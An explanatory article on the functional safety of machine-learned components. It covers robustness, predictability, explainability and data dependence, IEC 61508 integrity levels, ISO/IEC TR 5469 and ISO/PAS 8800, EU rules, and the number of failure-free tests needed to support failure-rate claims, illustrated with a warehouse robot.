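# Robustness, predictability, explainability and data dependence of AI systems in functional safety

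## Functional safety and what a learned component changes

Functional safety is the engineering discipline concerned with whether protective functions in machines, vehicles and industrial plants work when needed. Typical examples are the interlock that halts a press when someone opens its guard and the system that stops a train automatically. The discipline's general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Functional safety methods developed around hardware that wears out and software that people write from a specification. A learned component, such as a neural network, fits neither description because its behaviour comes from training on data. The robustness, predictability, explainability and data dependence of such components all matter for safety.

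### Hazard, risk and safety function

The basic terms come from IEC 61508 and are collected in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Good practice is to design hazards away where possible, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. Functional safety is part of the second step.

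Suppose a mobile robot carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The moving robot is the hazard, a collision with a person is the hazardous event, and standing still is the safe state. Cameras on the robot feed a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. For each image, the network outputs "person near" or "clear", and a controller applies the brakes when the output is "person near". The robot therefore has the usual three parts of a safety system, which Rausand describes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* as detectors, a logic solver and actuating items. Rausand adds that such a system must also not act without cause. A robot that braked for shadows would be safe, but its owners would be tempted to switch the safety function off.

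Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second, starts braking half a second after it captures an image, and then slows at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, and stops after 1.5 seconds in total. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. The gap between them shrinks by 4.4 metres, so the designers define "near" as within 5 metres.

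### Random failures, systematic failures and integrity levels

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from ageing or stress, such as a cracked solder joint or a failed camera chip. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but records from many similar parts give a usable failure rate. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation, and only changing that cause removes it. If an engineer calculated the robot's stopping distance for an empty robot, every loaded robot will stop too late. Replacing the controller with another of the same design won't correct the error, nor will adding a second one as a backup.

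The required dependability of a safety function comes in four grades, the safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level has two numerical bands. Low-demand use means at most one demand a year, and at most two for each proof test (a periodic check for hidden faults). For a function in that mode the band limits the average probability that it fails when called upon. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the band limits dangerous failures per hour. Rausand gives these values:

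| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

People cross the robot's path many times a day, so the hourly column applies. If the hazard analysis calls for SIL 2, the stop function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508, ends the table at SIL 4 because it treats the floors of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

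Engineers calculate the numbers in the table for hardware, not software. *IEC 62061*, a page by the automation company Pilz on the related standard for machinery, lists the same hourly bands up to SIL 3 under the heading of dangerous random hardware failures. Software does not age, so all its failures are systematic, and the IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The IEC still lets a developer claim that a safety function meets its numerical target, provided the developer has met all the requirements of the standard.

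For software, those requirements are mostly about method. In Part 3 of its draft third edition, the IEC (2025) takes the developer from a software safety requirements specification through architecture, coding, module testing and integration testing, with a binding annex on the choice of techniques and measures. Software therefore counts as SIL 2 if its developers built it the way the standard prescribes for SIL 2, even though nobody has observed it running for a million hours. The IEC justifies relying on method instead of observed operation by citing experience and judgement gained in industry. That experience is overwhelmingly with programs that people wrote. Whether it carries over to a network with trained parameters is an open question, which a new edition does not settle by itself. The IEC (2026) closed voting on the third edition of Part 1 on 13 November 2026 and has yet to publish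 it. The 2025 draft clarifies which kinds of AI fall within the scope but keeps the old wording on systematic failures.

### The safety case

Developers commonly bring all this together in a safety case. In Part 1 of the draft third edition, the IEC (2025) describes one as "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence" that a system meets the relevant requirements in its intended operational environment. A safety case thus has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

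The top claim for the robot might be that, in the marked aisles of one warehouse, it stops before touching anyone. The argument divides this into smaller claims that, if all true, rule out a collision.

| Claim | What must hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The network outputs "person near" whenever someone is within 5 metres | Tests on labelled images from the aisles |
| Timing | Braking begins within half a second of the image | Measurements under the heaviest computing load |
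| Braking | A fully loaded robot slows at 2 metres per second squared or more | Brake trials on the warehouse floor |
| Hardware | Dangerous hardware failures stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour | Component failure records, self-tests |
| Operation | The aisles, the people in them and the robot's settings stay as the other claims assume | Site rules, inspections, monitoring |

Engineers have long experience in supporting the timing, braking and hardware claims. The detection claim is different because the word "whenever" makes it cover every case, while its evidence is a finite set of images. Engineers must therefore justify generalizing from those images to every case. With written software, much of that justification comes from how people built the program.

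### Harm without any fault

A further difficulty predates the current interest in neural networks. The robot may hit someone even though nothing in it is broken and its code matches the specification, for example because the person was crouching behind a pallet where no camera could have detected them. Functional safety in the IEC 61508 sense depends on correct functioning, but here the system functioned correctly and its performance was still not good enough for the situation.

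This problem arose early in road vehicles, because a driver assistance system can misjudge a scene even when all its electronics work correctly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to cover harm that occurs without a malfunction, alongside ISO 26262, its functional safety standard for vehicles. Analysts using this approach look for the insufficiency (what the system cannot do, or what its specification leaves out) and the triggering condition that makes it lead to dangerous behaviour.

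*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is to keep following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This results from a specification insufficiency, because nobody specified that areas hidden from view exist and may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The remedy begins with adding hidden areas, and a competence for responding to them, to the specification. If machine-learned models handle perception and decision-making, the training set must therefore contain labelled hidden areas.

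### What learning changes

If the warehouse robot used a laser scanner instead of the network, the specification would state that the robot must brake whenever any measured distance falls below 5 metres. A line in the program would compare each measurement with 5. A reviewer could follow the requirement to that line, and the line to a test that uses distances just above and just below the limit. The ability to follow these links is called traceability, and much of conventional software assurance depends on it.

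The network's developers collect images, people label them, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the selection of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) together replace a formal specification of behaviour. A written requirement such as "detect people who are crouching" may exist in the project files, but the product reflects it only through a few thousand training photographs and their diffuse effect on millions of parameters.

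In a learned component, fixes for different risks can also interfere with each other. In conventional practice, each identified risk gets its own countermeasure, and engineers design the countermeasures so that they do not interfere and can be verified separately. Suppose the network misses people in dark clothing, and the team retrains it with ten thousand more images of them. Retraining can alter every parameter, so detection of people in dark clothing may improve while detection of crouching people gets worse. Without a module boundary, the team cannot assume that the rest of the network's behaviour is unchanged.

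Testing also loses one of its standard measures, code coverage. Different branches of ordinary software handle different situations, so testers record which lines and branches their tests have run to find situations they have not examined. A typical image network, however, performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty aisle can run practically all of its code. Full code coverage would therefore not show whether the network detects people. The Bureau of Indian Standards text attributes this to the structure of the software no longer corresponding to the structure of the problem.

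The libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic and the compilers that translate it are ordinary programs, and existing functional safety methods suit them. Engineers can also treat a learned model much like conventional software if it is simple enough for them to inspect its parameters after training and check them against what they know of the physics. Existing methods are difficult to apply to models with too many interdependent parameters for this kind of inspection, such as networks that recognise people in images.

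### Four properties, and the claims they threaten

Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct when inputs are disturbed or come from changed conditions. Under the detection claim, the system must still detect a person 3 metres away when the lens is dusty, low sun shines through the loading door, or vibration blurs the picture. Tests on clean images alone therefore do not support the claim. Nolte and colleagues attribute the problem to the high nonlinearity of neural networks, which lets them approximate very complicated relations between input and output but also means that a slight variation in the input can change the output a great deal.

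Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee a system's behaviour on untested inputs, including when it will be wrong. It differs from determinism, which means only that the same input always produces the same output. A trained network is usually deterministic, so if it classifies an image as "clear" once, it will do so every time. That does not help anyone foresee its output for the next frame, in which the person has moved an arm. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that the outputs of such systems can therefore seem probabilistic even though the algorithm is not.

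No one can foresee when an individual relay will fail, but engineers can predict the failure rate of ten thousand relays, and SIL calculations depend on that prediction. The network's errors are fixed in advance by its parameters, yet both individual errors and their overall rate are hard to predict. Under the IEC 61508 definition they are systematic failures, because they have a deterministic cause that only a change to the data or the design can remove. They look random because situations arise in the warehouse in no particular order. Poor predictability threatens the inference from tested images to untested ones, which the detection claim relies on. It also undermines the obvious fallback of having the robot slow down in situations where the network is likely to be wrong, because someone must first know which situations those are.

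Explainability is the degree to which the factors behind an output can be stated in a way people understand. Transparency concerns whether the people involved get appropriate information about a system's internal processes. A developer can publish every parameter of a network without explaining any of its decisions. If all the workers in the training images wore orange vests, the network may have learned to respond to the vest and hardly at all to the person. In that case, its test results will be excellent as long as the test images show the same workforce, but the claim that it detects people will be false for a visitor in a grey coat. An explanation that revealed the reliance on the vest would show that the evidence does not support the claim. Explanations also matter after an accident, because people can eliminate a systematic failure only by finding and changing its cause. Both uses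 are subject to a caution in the Bureau of Indian Standards text that a system can give a clear and coherent account of its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete.

Data dependence means that a learned component's training data, including their gaps and errors, determine its behaviour. Networks do handle many images unlike any in their training set, so the rule in the same text that "What is not in the data cannot be learned" is too strong if taken literally. But nobody can list beforehand which unseen cases a network will handle, and this is a problem for a safety case. If no wheelchair user appears in the training images, the network may or may not detect one. Wrong labels are a primary cause of errors in learning, and if the people who labelled the test images made the same mistakes, the tests will not reveal them. Data dependence therefore weakens the detection claim. It also ties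 that claim to the operation claim, because the data describe the warehouse as it was when they were collected.

### When the warehouse changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in training or testing and the data encountered in operation. Two forms need separate names because they call for different responses. If x is an image and y is the correct answer for it, the probability of encountering the pair is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often images like x occur and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer given x.

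In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, people start wearing hooded coats in winter, or the company adds a night shift. The correct output for an image of a person in a hooded coat at 3 metres is the same as before, but such images used to be rare and are now common. If the network was already weak on them, its error rate rises even though the network has not changed, and a test result averaged over summer images no longer describes its performance.

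In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the right answer for the same input is no longer what it was. Suppose that the company raises the robot's speed from 2 to 3 metres per second. By the same arithmetic as before, the robot now travels 3.75 metres before it stops, the approaching person covers 3.2 metres in the 2 seconds this takes, and the safe limit moves from 5 metres to about 7. An image of someone 6 metres away, which was correctly "clear" at the old speed, now requires "person near". The Bureau of Indian Standards text uses the term inconsistently. Its definition includes a change in the distribution of inputs, but in its own example, also about a machine that runs faster, the inputs stay the same. The narrower sense, in which only the right answer needs to change, is more useful for a safety case. A monitor that compares incoming images with the training images might notice the hooded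 coats, but it cannot notice the higher speed, because the images look exactly as they did. Only the operation claim, with its control over the robot's settings, guards against this kind of drift.

### How much of this is new

Nolte and colleagues, from a German university and from vehicle, rail and semiconductor companies, dispute that learning is the main source of the difficulty. They argue that current research and standards divide "AI-related" from "non-AI-related" problems too sharply. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has a slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the standard development scheme in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is not the only thing that breaks it, because an automated car must operate in an open environment where developers cannot foresee every situation, even if engineers write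 all of its software by hand. In their example of the hidden pedestrian, the risk comes from an incomplete description of the street, which is there before anyone decides how to implement the system.

The paper acknowledges that some problems are specific to AI, including the opacity of models with up to trillions of parameters, large changes in output after small changes in input, and the need to argue that a dataset is sufficient. The disagreement is therefore about what share of the problems is specific to AI. The paper does not measure that share, since it is a position paper with an invented case and no count of failures by cause.

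Each side is partly right. If the warehouse robot went back to using a laser scanner instead of a neural network, a person hidden behind a rack would still be a problem, and so would a worker on a scooter who approaches much faster than 1.6 metres per second. These problems come from gaps in the designers' description of the warehouse, and Nolte and colleagues are correct that a neural network neither causes nor fixes them. But removing the network would eliminate one kind of error that an open environment does not explain, in which the system misses a person standing in plain view, in good light, 3 metres away, for no reason that anyone can give.

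The two difficulties tend to occur together, because developers use learned components largely where the surroundings are too complex for written rules. However, they require different measures. Fencing off the aisles and banning scooters narrows the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the robot is meant to work) and so reduces the number of situations nobody thought of. These measures do much less to show that the network will detect the people who are still allowed in.

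## What the standards say about these properties

A standard records what a committee of experts could agree on. It is good evidence of which questions experienced engineers want answered and which techniques they trust, but weaker evidence that those techniques work, because committees rarely run their own experiments.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged, is the most general document on learned components. It is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) explains that its drafters worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. Part of the drafters' work was to find out how far that older standard can be applied to learned components.

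### Which IEC 61508-3 techniques carry over

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists AI in one row of its software architecture table, as "artificial intelligence – fault correction", and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. The row covers programs that reason about faults during operation and try to correct them, so it does not strictly apply to a network that detects people. The drafters wrote the other rows with ordinary programs in mind. The AI row is now under review.

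Annex A of TR 5469 assesses each technique in IEC 61508-3 across nineteen tables. The main conclusions are as follows.

| Technique | Does it carry over to a neural network? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes, execution-time analysis, configuration management | Yes | They do not depend on how the function got its behaviour |
| Independent monitors and diverse redundancy | Yes | The training data should differ too, as well as the software and hardware |
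| Black-box tests on classes of input | Yes | See below |
| Tracing safety requirements to software | In part | Nobody can easily list every way a pedestrian may look, for example in a wheelchair |
| Formal proof | In part | It is feasible for portions of the code, hardly for the whole application |
| Structural test coverage | In part | It works on libraries and on the code that describes the model, but covering the input space is hard |
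| Coding standards, restricted programming languages | Libraries only | They are very difficult to apply to the model itself |
| Limits on module size and complexity | After redefinition | Engineers count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Stateless design | No | The annex gives no reason |

In most of these verdicts, techniques that treat the component from outside still apply, but techniques that examine how someone wrote the program do not, because nobody wrote the parameters. The verdict on stateless design is an exception. A stateless program keeps no memory from one input to the next, and an ordinary image network already works that way once training is over.

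A technique can also be "applicable" to a neural network yet provide weaker evidence than it does for simpler software. In black-box testing, engineers group the inputs that a program should treat alike and test a few from each group. A laser scanner's program makes a single comparison with 5 metres, so one test on each side of the limit provides a great deal of evidence. For the network, testers define a group such as "adult, standing, 3 metres away, good light", but nothing inside the network guarantees the same output for every image in that group. Engineers can still use the technique, but each passed test is weaker evidence about the untested images. The annex does not make this distinction. Its opening note also limits the review to elements that existing standards already suit, although many of its comments concern models that those standards do not suit.

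The annex suggests that when a requirement such as "detect all pedestrians" is too vague to trace, developers can borrow from the standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1. These standards break person detection down into measurable functions, which can be required of a neural network as well as a light curtain. For example, a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance.

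### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI along two axes. The first, the usage level, depends on how the AI relates to the safety function. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automated decisions | A network whose output applies the brakes |
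| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool that helps write the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool that helps write the program for the lens report |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids people, so that the stop function acts less often |
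| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of strict separation | A network that reads pallet labels on a separate computer |

At levels A1 to C the component may learn only during development. At level D it may go on learning in operation.

The second axis is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods that cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods cover the rest. A single component can span several classes. For example, the libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are typically Class I, and the trained model that runs on them is Class II or III.

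Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level and for all classes at level D. For Class II at levels A1 to C, the developer must assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" from existing risk-reduction concepts and the methods that TR 5469 reviews. For Class III at those levels, no adequate set was known when TR 5469 came out in 2024.

The usage level is partly a design choice. If the robot's makers assigned the stop function to a certified laser scanner and used the network only to slow the robot down earlier, the network's usage level would change from A1 to C. TR 5469 mentions this kind of change as an option when testing is too hard, and it favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies on better AI alone.

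The class is harder to determine because it depends on what methods people know and whether they judge those methods good enough. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same network is Class II or Class III, and the scheme contains no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### From a property to an acceptance criterion

For technology outside Class I, TR 5469 provides a procedure in place of the missing specification. It divides the making and running of an AI system into three stages: data acquisition; knowledge induction, in which training and human expertise produce the model; and the processing of inputs and generation of outputs. Developers choose desirable properties for each stage, break each property into topics, find methods that address each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

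In the example of a dusty camera lens, the property is robustness and the stage is the generation of outputs. One topic is how different kinds of dust change the network's output. A method is to test the network on images taken through dirty lenses, and an acceptance criterion might be a maximum share of people the network fails to detect at each level of dirt.

The criteria then go into an overall argument, which must show that they are consistent with a general principle of acceptable risk. One such principle is ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning that a new system must be at least as good as what it replaces. This last step matters most, because someone has to explain why a rate of, say, one missed person in ten thousand dusty images is low enough. The three-stage procedure requires this explanation but does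 not provide it.

### The mobile robot example

The second worked example in TR 5469 is a platform that carries materials around a warehouse. It has several safety functions, including an emergency stop and a speed limit, but only the protective stop uses machine learning. Cameras feed a neural network that produces a depth image, in which each pixel holds an estimated distance. Ordinary software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything violates the safety limits, and if so sends a stop signal to the motor.

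The network and its depth image have usage level A1 because they are part of the safety system and can lead to a stop without human involvement. The analysis excludes the rest of the chain because existing standards cover it.

Having the network output a distance, rather than "person near" or "clear", helps the safety case. The 5-metre limit stays in written code, where a reviewer can find it. If the company raises the robot's speed, an engineer changes that number, and the network's task stays the same. Engineers can also check the network's distances with a tape measure. They still have to show that the network does not fail to detect the person.

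For this network the drafters chose six properties. The last column gives the nearest equivalent among robustness, predictability, explainability and data dependence.

| Property in the example | Main question about the robot | Stages where it applies | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must the network do, and how many images of which kinds are enough? | All three | Data dependence |
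| Domain shift | What if the site differs from the training environment? | Induction, output | Robustness and data dependence |
| Verifiability | How do engineers assess performance, and how does this relate to sensor standards? | Induction, output | Predictability, in part |
| Robustness | What do hardware, surroundings and ageing do to the output? | Acquisition, output | Robustness |
| Interpretability | Are the results understandable, and are they what the safety requirements lead one to expect? | Induction, output | Explainability |
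| Transparency | Does anyone understand the model's parts and the reasons for design choices? | Induction | Explainability |

The mapping is loose. The sixth property is "transparency" in the document's list and "explainability" in its table of stages, although the document defines the two words differently elsewhere. Robustness has no entry under knowledge induction, but a different chapter recommends several training methods for improving it.

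Of these properties, predictability is covered least well. Verifiability concerns how well engineers can measure performance, which is related to foreseeing errors on new inputs but not the same. A companion example about an automated car includes "generalization" and "confidence", which are closer to predictability. The robot example includes neither, even though a robot that could detect an unreliable depth image could slow down in time.

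The document gives the full analysis for only one combination, verifiability at the output stage. Developers must first define what counts as a correct output and which inputs they will evaluate, then set performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. They must trace the results to requirements in the sensor standards. They must also check for effects that appear only when several factors combine, such as low sun and a wet floor, and set the criteria for stopping verification in advance.

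The four levels of indicator matter because a developer who looked only at the average error per pixel might accept a network that had missed a person. In a depth image of 300,000 pixels, a person 5 metres away might fill 3,000. If the network missed the person and gave the distance to the wall behind, 12 metres away, each of those pixels would be wrong by 7 metres. If every other pixel were correct, the average error over the image would be only 7 centimetres.

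Still, the analysis contains no numbers. It requires "predetermined stopping criteria" but does not specify them. The network then counts as Class II because the same procedure yields a set of available methods for every property. This rating did not require anyone to show that a network built with those methods stops for people often enough.

An annex on verification comes somewhat closer to the grading in IEC 61508. For applications with low robustness requirements, it lists general precautions such as cross-validation, in which developers train on several subsets of the data and test each time on the rest. For medium requirements, it adds training on deliberately disturbed inputs. For high requirements, it adds an evaluation of the "safe radius", the size of disturbance within which the network's answer provably stays the same. The annex does not link these three grades to SILs, and the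 document acknowledges that ensuring robustness "is currently a difficult problem".

### Road vehicles

The car industry has a more detailed document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It applies to AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm without a malfunction. It takes its general framework from TR 5469 but does not explicitly use that report's usage levels and classes. It does not cover hazard analysis, which is a task for the engineers of the whole vehicle.

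ISO says in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. It therefore focuses on how to build an assurance argument for each project. An assurance argument is the part of a safety case that connects claims about the AI system to evidence. It draws on the system's safety-related properties, the data, tests and monitoring after release.

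The risks behind this approach are similar to those in functional safety generally. *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介* (陳, 2025), a set of slides from a Taiwanese technology law institute, groups them as unpredictability, unexplainability, heavy dependence on data, and variation in the environment.

A worked example from the chip maker Qualcomm shows how a property becomes a requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway, the driver may let go of the wheel where the system cannot steer safely.

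ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. In this case the rating was "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, however, the residual risk needed assessment because the harm could be severe and the driver could not always prevent it. A developer who relied on the ISO 26262 rating alone would have had no safety reason to examine the network closely.

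Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements from three properties. For robustness, accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. For reliability, at least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. For fairness, accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. A separate hazard analysis adds two requirements. The component must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within a tenth of a second if the score drops below 0.80.

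These numbers make the requirements testable, which is an improvement over TR 5469, but they are hard to reconcile. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement also limits errors to one in that time. The second limit may count episodes of error rather than single classifications, but the requirement does not specify this. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the figures as a proof of concept and do not derive them from an accident rate. They propose measuring the resulting risk in validation, comparing it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high. This assumes that the target has already been divided among the vehicle's components, and critics fault PAS 8800 for the same assumption.

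The chapter on data in PAS 8800 treats a dataset much as older standards treat a component. Developers analyse how the dataset could compromise safety, write requirements for it, design and assemble it, verify it against the requirements, validate it, and maintain it during use. Each safety requirement on the AI system should be linked in both directions to the matching data requirements. In the Qualcomm example, the 2% limit implies that the test data must contain enough scenes from each kind of area, on both dry and wet roads. If wet rural roads later turn out to be almost absent from the data, the link shows which safety requirement is no longer supported.

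The argument must also remain valid after release, and here the standards directly address distribution shift. The specification includes collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the argument. Abbaspour and colleagues add that any modified AI system needs new approval before it goes back into operation.

### Documents in preparation

The successor to TR 5469 is a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It comes from a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The first part will contain requirements, which TR 5469 does not. The second gives guidance and the third examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3* describes the examples as meant for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so the series would supplement IEC 61508.

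Work on the ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is slow. Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. For Part 3, voting on the committee draft, an intermediate stage, closed on 11 April 2026.

ISO has listed PAS 8800 as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. The revision is due to replace it with a full international standard in several parts, beginning with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts. In June 2026, work began on two supporting reports, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

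Another automotive project may provide the numbers that the existing documents lack. On 8 September, 王 (2026) reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that China would lead an international standard on automotive AI safety for the first time, with Chinese and American experts as joint project leaders. Li Bo, of China's automotive standards institute, gave a failure rate for automated driving of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this figure among AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

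One incident per 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least strict level in IEC 61508. The comparison is rough because SIL limits apply to dangerous failures, and Li's remark does not define an incident. Nobody could call the target strict or lax without separating harmless disengagements from collisions. Dividing the target among subsystems gives each a stricter limit. If five subsystems had equal shares and a failure of any one counted as an incident, each could fail only once in 50,000 hours. A numerical target is still useful because a developer can fail to meet it.

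In 2022, Egawa and Mariani listed a planned process standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI, then numbered AS6983, and a working group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. The joint document of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE is now numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which centres on "learning assurance". These planned activities are meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in data and training, and that the model generalises and is robust. This approach resembles the reliance on method in IEC 61508-3.

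### European law

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU AI Act sets legal requirements on several of the same concerns for systems it classes as high-risk, which include certain safety components of products. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life, though the Act gives no numerical threshold for "appropriate" or "sufficiently".

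These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Legislators delayed the duties so that companies would have the necessary standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The law relies on these standards to give its general terms a practical meaning, but they are unfinished.

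The Machinery Regulation affects the warehouse robot sooner, as it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The reasons given in its recitals include dependence on data and opacity. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. The robot's maker also cannot rely only on the August 2028 date in the AI Act, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amended rules.

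### What agreement can support

In a safety case, documents of this kind are most useful for exposing omissions. If the robot's developers never considered how the warehouse might come to differ from their training images, an assessor can point to TR 5469 and ask why. The developers would find it hard to dismiss the question as eccentric, because people from many companies and countries have agreed that it needs an answer.

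The standards do not show that a developer who answers every question in them will reach a given level of risk. TR 5469 contains no record of experience with learned components comparable to the industrial experience behind IEC 61508, and it warns that even a well-designed dataset gives "no guarantee" that training will produce the intended behaviour. A developer who has followed the whole procedure can therefore claim only to have checked for the problems that experts expect. To claim, for example, that a robot fails to detect a person less than once in a million hours, the developer also needs evidence about the robot's performance.

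## How much testing can show about failure rates

The most direct way to get such evidence is to have people approach the robot many times and count how often it fails to stop. The number of successful stops limits how strong a statistical claim the test can support.

### Counting tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the robot fails on one demand, meaning one occasion when a person comes near and it has to stop. If demands are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot with p = 0.001 gets through 100 demands without a failure about 90% of the time, so 100 successes are poor evidence that a robot is any better than that. Testers therefore choose n so large that such a robot would rarely pass. For a confidence level C they require (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 1 − C, which gives

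n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. For p = 0.001, the exact figure is 2,995 demands at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that 95% confidence here means only that, if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free run this long would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot is good enough.

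One failure raises the number of demands required for p = 0.001 from 2,995 to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. Testers should decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. If a team plans for 2,995 demands, sees one failure and only then extends the run to 4,740, a robot with p = 0.001 gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the engineers retrain the network to fix the failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

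By the same reasoning, the number of failure-free hours needed to support a claimed hourly failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate. A claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours needs about 30 million failure-free hours, or about 34 years with a hundred robots running day and night. The warehouse robot's SIL 2 target is ten times less demanding but still needs about 3 million hours.

Claims about failures per demand are easy to confuse with claims about failures per hour. Suppose 20 people an hour come near the robot. Showing a failure probability of 0.001 per demand takes 2,995 stops without a failure, but at that probability the robot would still miss one person every 50 hours on average. The target of one failure per million hours corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per demand, which takes 60 million stops without a failure to show.

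### Where the numbers become impractical

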